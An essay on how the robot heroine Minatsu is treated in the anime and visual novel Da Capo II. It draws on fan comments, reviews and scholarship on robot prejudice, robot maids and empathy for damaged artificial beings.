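Omni raised the robot theme on Random Curiosity after episode 12, in which Minatsu saves Maya's brother from a van and the school warms to her. Omni wrote that it "wasn't very satisfying" that a single incident changed everyone's mind, and asked what had happened to the driver. Readers discussed the driver and the wrecked van, but not the school's sudden change of mind.

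Three readers in that discussion gave opinions of Minatsu. One had been following the series mostly to see what the writers would do with her, and found it "a bit pedantic" so far. Another called her and Koko the two least popular heroines and had already had "enough robot story from To Heart", an older romance series. A third liked Minatsu and her story, and was probably the same person who defended the anime as "pretty true to the game", even though its writers had combined several routes.

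When the second season ended in June 2008, Random Curiosity's reviewer called the whole adaptation "rather ho-hum" but decided that the first season "wasn't completely wasted" because it had introduced the characters and prepared some of the later storylines. The robot Minatsu's storyline was not one of these, so the praise doesn't apply to it. In the comments, two readers complained that Yoshiyuki was like a robot, meaning that he showed too little emotion, although Minatsu is among the series' most excitable characters.

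Each post drew only a few dozen comments, from people who had chosen to read an English-language anime blog. One persistent supporter also seems to have written much of the praise, as a reader of the episode 7 post noticed at the time. The comments show which objections occurred to viewers, but not how many viewers shared them.

### What reviewers noticed

Reviewers of the English game have less to say about robots. Chris Melchin, who reviewed it for Operation Rainfall, thinks Minatsu's voice suits her character well. His main complaint is that Yoshiyuki is infuriatingly slow to notice anyone's feelings, including his own, and he finds Koko's and Nanaka's routes somewhat predictable. He doesn't discuss how people treat Minatsu, perhaps because he is avoiding spoilers. Denshahime, who reviewed the game for Fuwanovel, gives it ten out of ten and credits the music for much of its effect, but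 doesn't mention Minatsu or robots.

Viewers of the anime noticed more. On Anime-Planet, mahius writes that Minatsu has emotions and free will, "things that folks generally don't seem to appreciate in robots". On this reading, people object to her because she is too much like a person. A review of the second season there sums up the first as a failed romance and "the whole android debate". It calls that season lacklustre and gets Minatsu's surname wrong, which suggests that the debate made little impression on the reviewer.

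TV Tropes contributors come closest to naming the theme. They list the hostility of most of the students, especially Maya, under "Fantastic Racism", the site's label for prejudice involving invented kinds of beings. The label fits the gossiping students fairly well but Maya less well, since she has a family grievance and knows that Minatsu is not to blame for it. Contributors apply these labels to a great many works, so using one does not require much thought about this story.

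All these writers wrote in English. Japanese players could read Minatsu's route more than four years before the translation appeared, and they bought enough copies of the game to put it at the top of one shop's chart. Sales rankings and a popularity poll cannot show what they thought of her treatment.

### Does the rescue prove anything?

Omni's complaint about episode 12 deserves more attention than the readers gave it. Minatsu's classmates accept her after she throws herself in front of a van to save a human child. They ask nothing like this of one another. If she has to risk destruction before they treat her decently, perhaps they still have a low opinion of robots and have made an exception for her.

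In *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題*, a Japanese article on prejudice against people who use robots, Kureha (2024) uses definitions from social psychology. A stereotype is an image of a group's members as sharing certain traits. It becomes a prejudice when a feeling such as dislike goes with it, and discrimination when that prejudice leads people to treat someone unfairly. Kureha does not discuss *Da Capo II*, but these distinctions apply easily to Kazami Academy and help to separate what changed there from what did not.

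The rescue can disprove only a sweeping stereotype, such as the belief that no robot would ever protect a human. A student who believed that robots generally have no feelings can still believe it, because in the anime this is true of the standard model. Minatsu is an exception, and her classmates can say so without being unfair to her. They may like her very much and still think of every other robot as they did before. The rescue doesn't end discrimination either, since the school's board expels her the same day that her classmates applaud her.

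Kureha also argues that even if a group really has some tendency, no one is entitled to assume that an individual member shares it. By that standard, Minatsu's classmates were wrong to prejudge her before the accident, whatever most robots are like, and she did not need to prove herself.

Someone defending the episode could point out that Minatsu already had friends. Yoshiyuki is the clearest case. He learns that she is a robot on the day he wakes her, and he befriends her over the following weeks although she has done him no favours. Yume's case is harder to judge, because she learns that Minatsu is a robot when Minatsu saves her life in episode 8, which also gives her a reason to be grateful. But Yume already liked her before that.

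Kureha mentions that psychologists have studied suitable contact with members of a group as one remedy for prejudice. Yoshiyuki's friendship with Minatsu looks like an example. Her classmates had also spent weeks with her, but they thought she was human, and that contact seems to have done little to prevent prejudice when the rumours spread. After the rescue, some of them may have realised that they had known her quite well all along, which would explain the apologies better than admiration for her courage does.

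Maya changes her mind for a different reason. By the time of the accident, she has already given up her sweeping belief about robots but still dislikes them. More evidence would not help her much, whereas gratitude at least gets her talking to Minatsu.

Humans also have to earn Minatsu's good opinion to some extent. According to Random Curiosity, she reluctantly apologises for the trouble after Yoshiyuki finds her some chocolate-covered bananas in the second episode. Each side softens after receiving help, but Minatsu suffers far more in the process. She is hit by a van, while Yoshiyuki has to explain himself to his friends.

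The writers may have seen the problem themselves, since they could have ended the story at the applause if they believed that heroism settles the question of a robot's place. Omni, writing before the last episode, acknowledged that Minatsu's story was not over. Even so, the complaint holds for most of the school. The students later boycott classes for Minatsu's sake, but it is hard to tell whether they would do the same for a robot they had never met.

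### Multi and the robot maid

The reader who was tired of robot stories was presumably thinking of Multi, the robot in *To Heart*, a romance series by the studio Leaf that began in the late 1990s. Multi is a prototype maid robot who attends the hero's high school for a trial period. Like Minatsu, she is a robot girl with feelings who turns up at a school and befriends a human boy. But Multi is eager to serve people and doesn't hide that she is a robot, while Minatsu starts out hating people, isn't a maid and attends in secret. Multi's story starts with an official trial at the school, whereas Minatsu gets one only at the very end of the game.

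Other comparisons with *To Heart* have little to do with the robot. A commenter on Random Curiosity's post about episode 7 noted that the hero of *To Heart* starts with the main girl, spends most of the episodes with other characters and returns to her at the end. *Da Capo II* seemed to the commenter to be going the same way. Koko ended the relationship five episodes later.

In *Artificial Intimacy*, Bruno traces the robot maid character type back to *To Heart*. The article does not mention *Da Capo II*. Its main example is another Japanese game of 2006, *Kikaijikake no Ibu*, in which a software developer flees with two female robots after his company decides to use them as weapons. The robots know very little about the world at first and gradually come to see themselves as humans' equals. Their capacity for emotion grows as they become closer to the hero.

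Bruno argues that games like this place the robot in a submissive role. The player is not free either, because the story works only if he accepts the part the designers wrote for him. In this game, that part combines warden, substitute father and heroic rescuer, among other roles.

Minatsu fits this pattern only in part. She has a temper and firm opinions from the moment she wakes, before Yoshiyuki has taught her anything. But she depends on him for help, and she becomes gentler as she gets to know him. Bruno also notes that a robot in an otherwise present-day setting is usually comic, as Minatsu is in much of the material about bananas.

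Seen this way, the rescue looks worse. Minatsu wins over a school that regards robots as tools by making a great sacrifice to do something useful for a human. Her choice does set her apart from a tool, because nobody ordered her to do it and she did it for the brother of someone who had treated her as an enemy. Still, her classmates might have learned more from a robot who refused to help them with something and kept their friendship.

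Bruno is cautious about reading too much into single games because their makers reuse so many stock elements that convention is hard to separate from intention. The same caution applies to Minatsu, whose bananas and key were already part of Miharu's character.

### Sympathy for a damaged robot

In the dissertation on violence against robots, Sexton closely examines a novel by Philip K. Dick, a short story by Park Min-gyu, the manga *Land of the Lustrous* and the game *Detroit: Become Human*, but not *Da Capo II*. Sexton argues that stories often turn artificial humans into "subjects of empathy" by having them suffer and break. The dissertation also discusses Isaac Asimov's division of robot stories into those where the robot is a menace and those where it is an object of pity. In *Da Capo II*, Minatsu begins as a comic menace who plans to take over the world, and by episode 12 she is lying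 in the road without power.

The order of events in that episode fits Sexton's argument. When someone puts Minatsu's shoes in the incinerator, she says she is used to it, and hardly anyone besides Yoshiyuki seems to care. People at the school change their minds only after a van hits her. Sexton draws on the scholar Elaine Scarry, who observed that people are certain of their own pain and inclined to doubt other people's. People would doubt a robot's pain even more, because many assume that robots feel nothing. The accident harms Minatsu in a way that her classmates cannot easily dismiss.

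Sympathy can't be the whole explanation, though. Her classmates applaud her, as people do for courage, and some apologise. If damage alone won people over, Miaki's destruction in the later games should have shocked the public into protecting robots, but her attacker received a light sentence.

Sexton also cites Jennifer Robertson's observation that Japanese popular culture tends to present robots as "benign and human friendly", with Astro Boy and Doraemon as the best-known examples. The hostility on Hatsunejima is unusual by comparison, but Minatsu herself is less so, because she soon turns out to be as friendly as those characters.

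### The people who befriend robots

Kureha's article is mainly about prejudice against humans who keep company with robots. Its example from fiction is *Time of Eve*, an anime first released online from 2008 to 2009, about a café where customers must not distinguish between humans and robots. Outside the café, people mock anyone who treats an android as a person. In a street interview on television, someone guesses that such people are lonely and have no friends. Kureha finds similar assumptions in real discussions of robots for elderly people, and points out that research does not support the idea that old people are generally lonelier than other people.

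Yoshiyuki largely escapes this prejudice. Maya challenges his friendship with Minatsu, but nobody seems to suggest that he befriends a robot because he can't get on with humans. That would be hard to argue, since he has a girlfriend, two devoted sisters and many friends.

The stereotype is more likely to fall on the game's players. Kureha compares it to the image of *otaku*, devoted fans of anime and games, as people who turn to fiction because they cannot form real relationships. The article cites a counterexample, Akihiko Kondo, who has publicly declared his marriage to the virtual singer Hatsune Miku and says that he has never felt lonely. One man's testimony is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that readers who liked Minatsu lacked human company. Under the episode 12 post on Random Curiosity, several of them stopped discussing the anime because they were worried about a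 regular who had been missing from their chat channel for two weeks.
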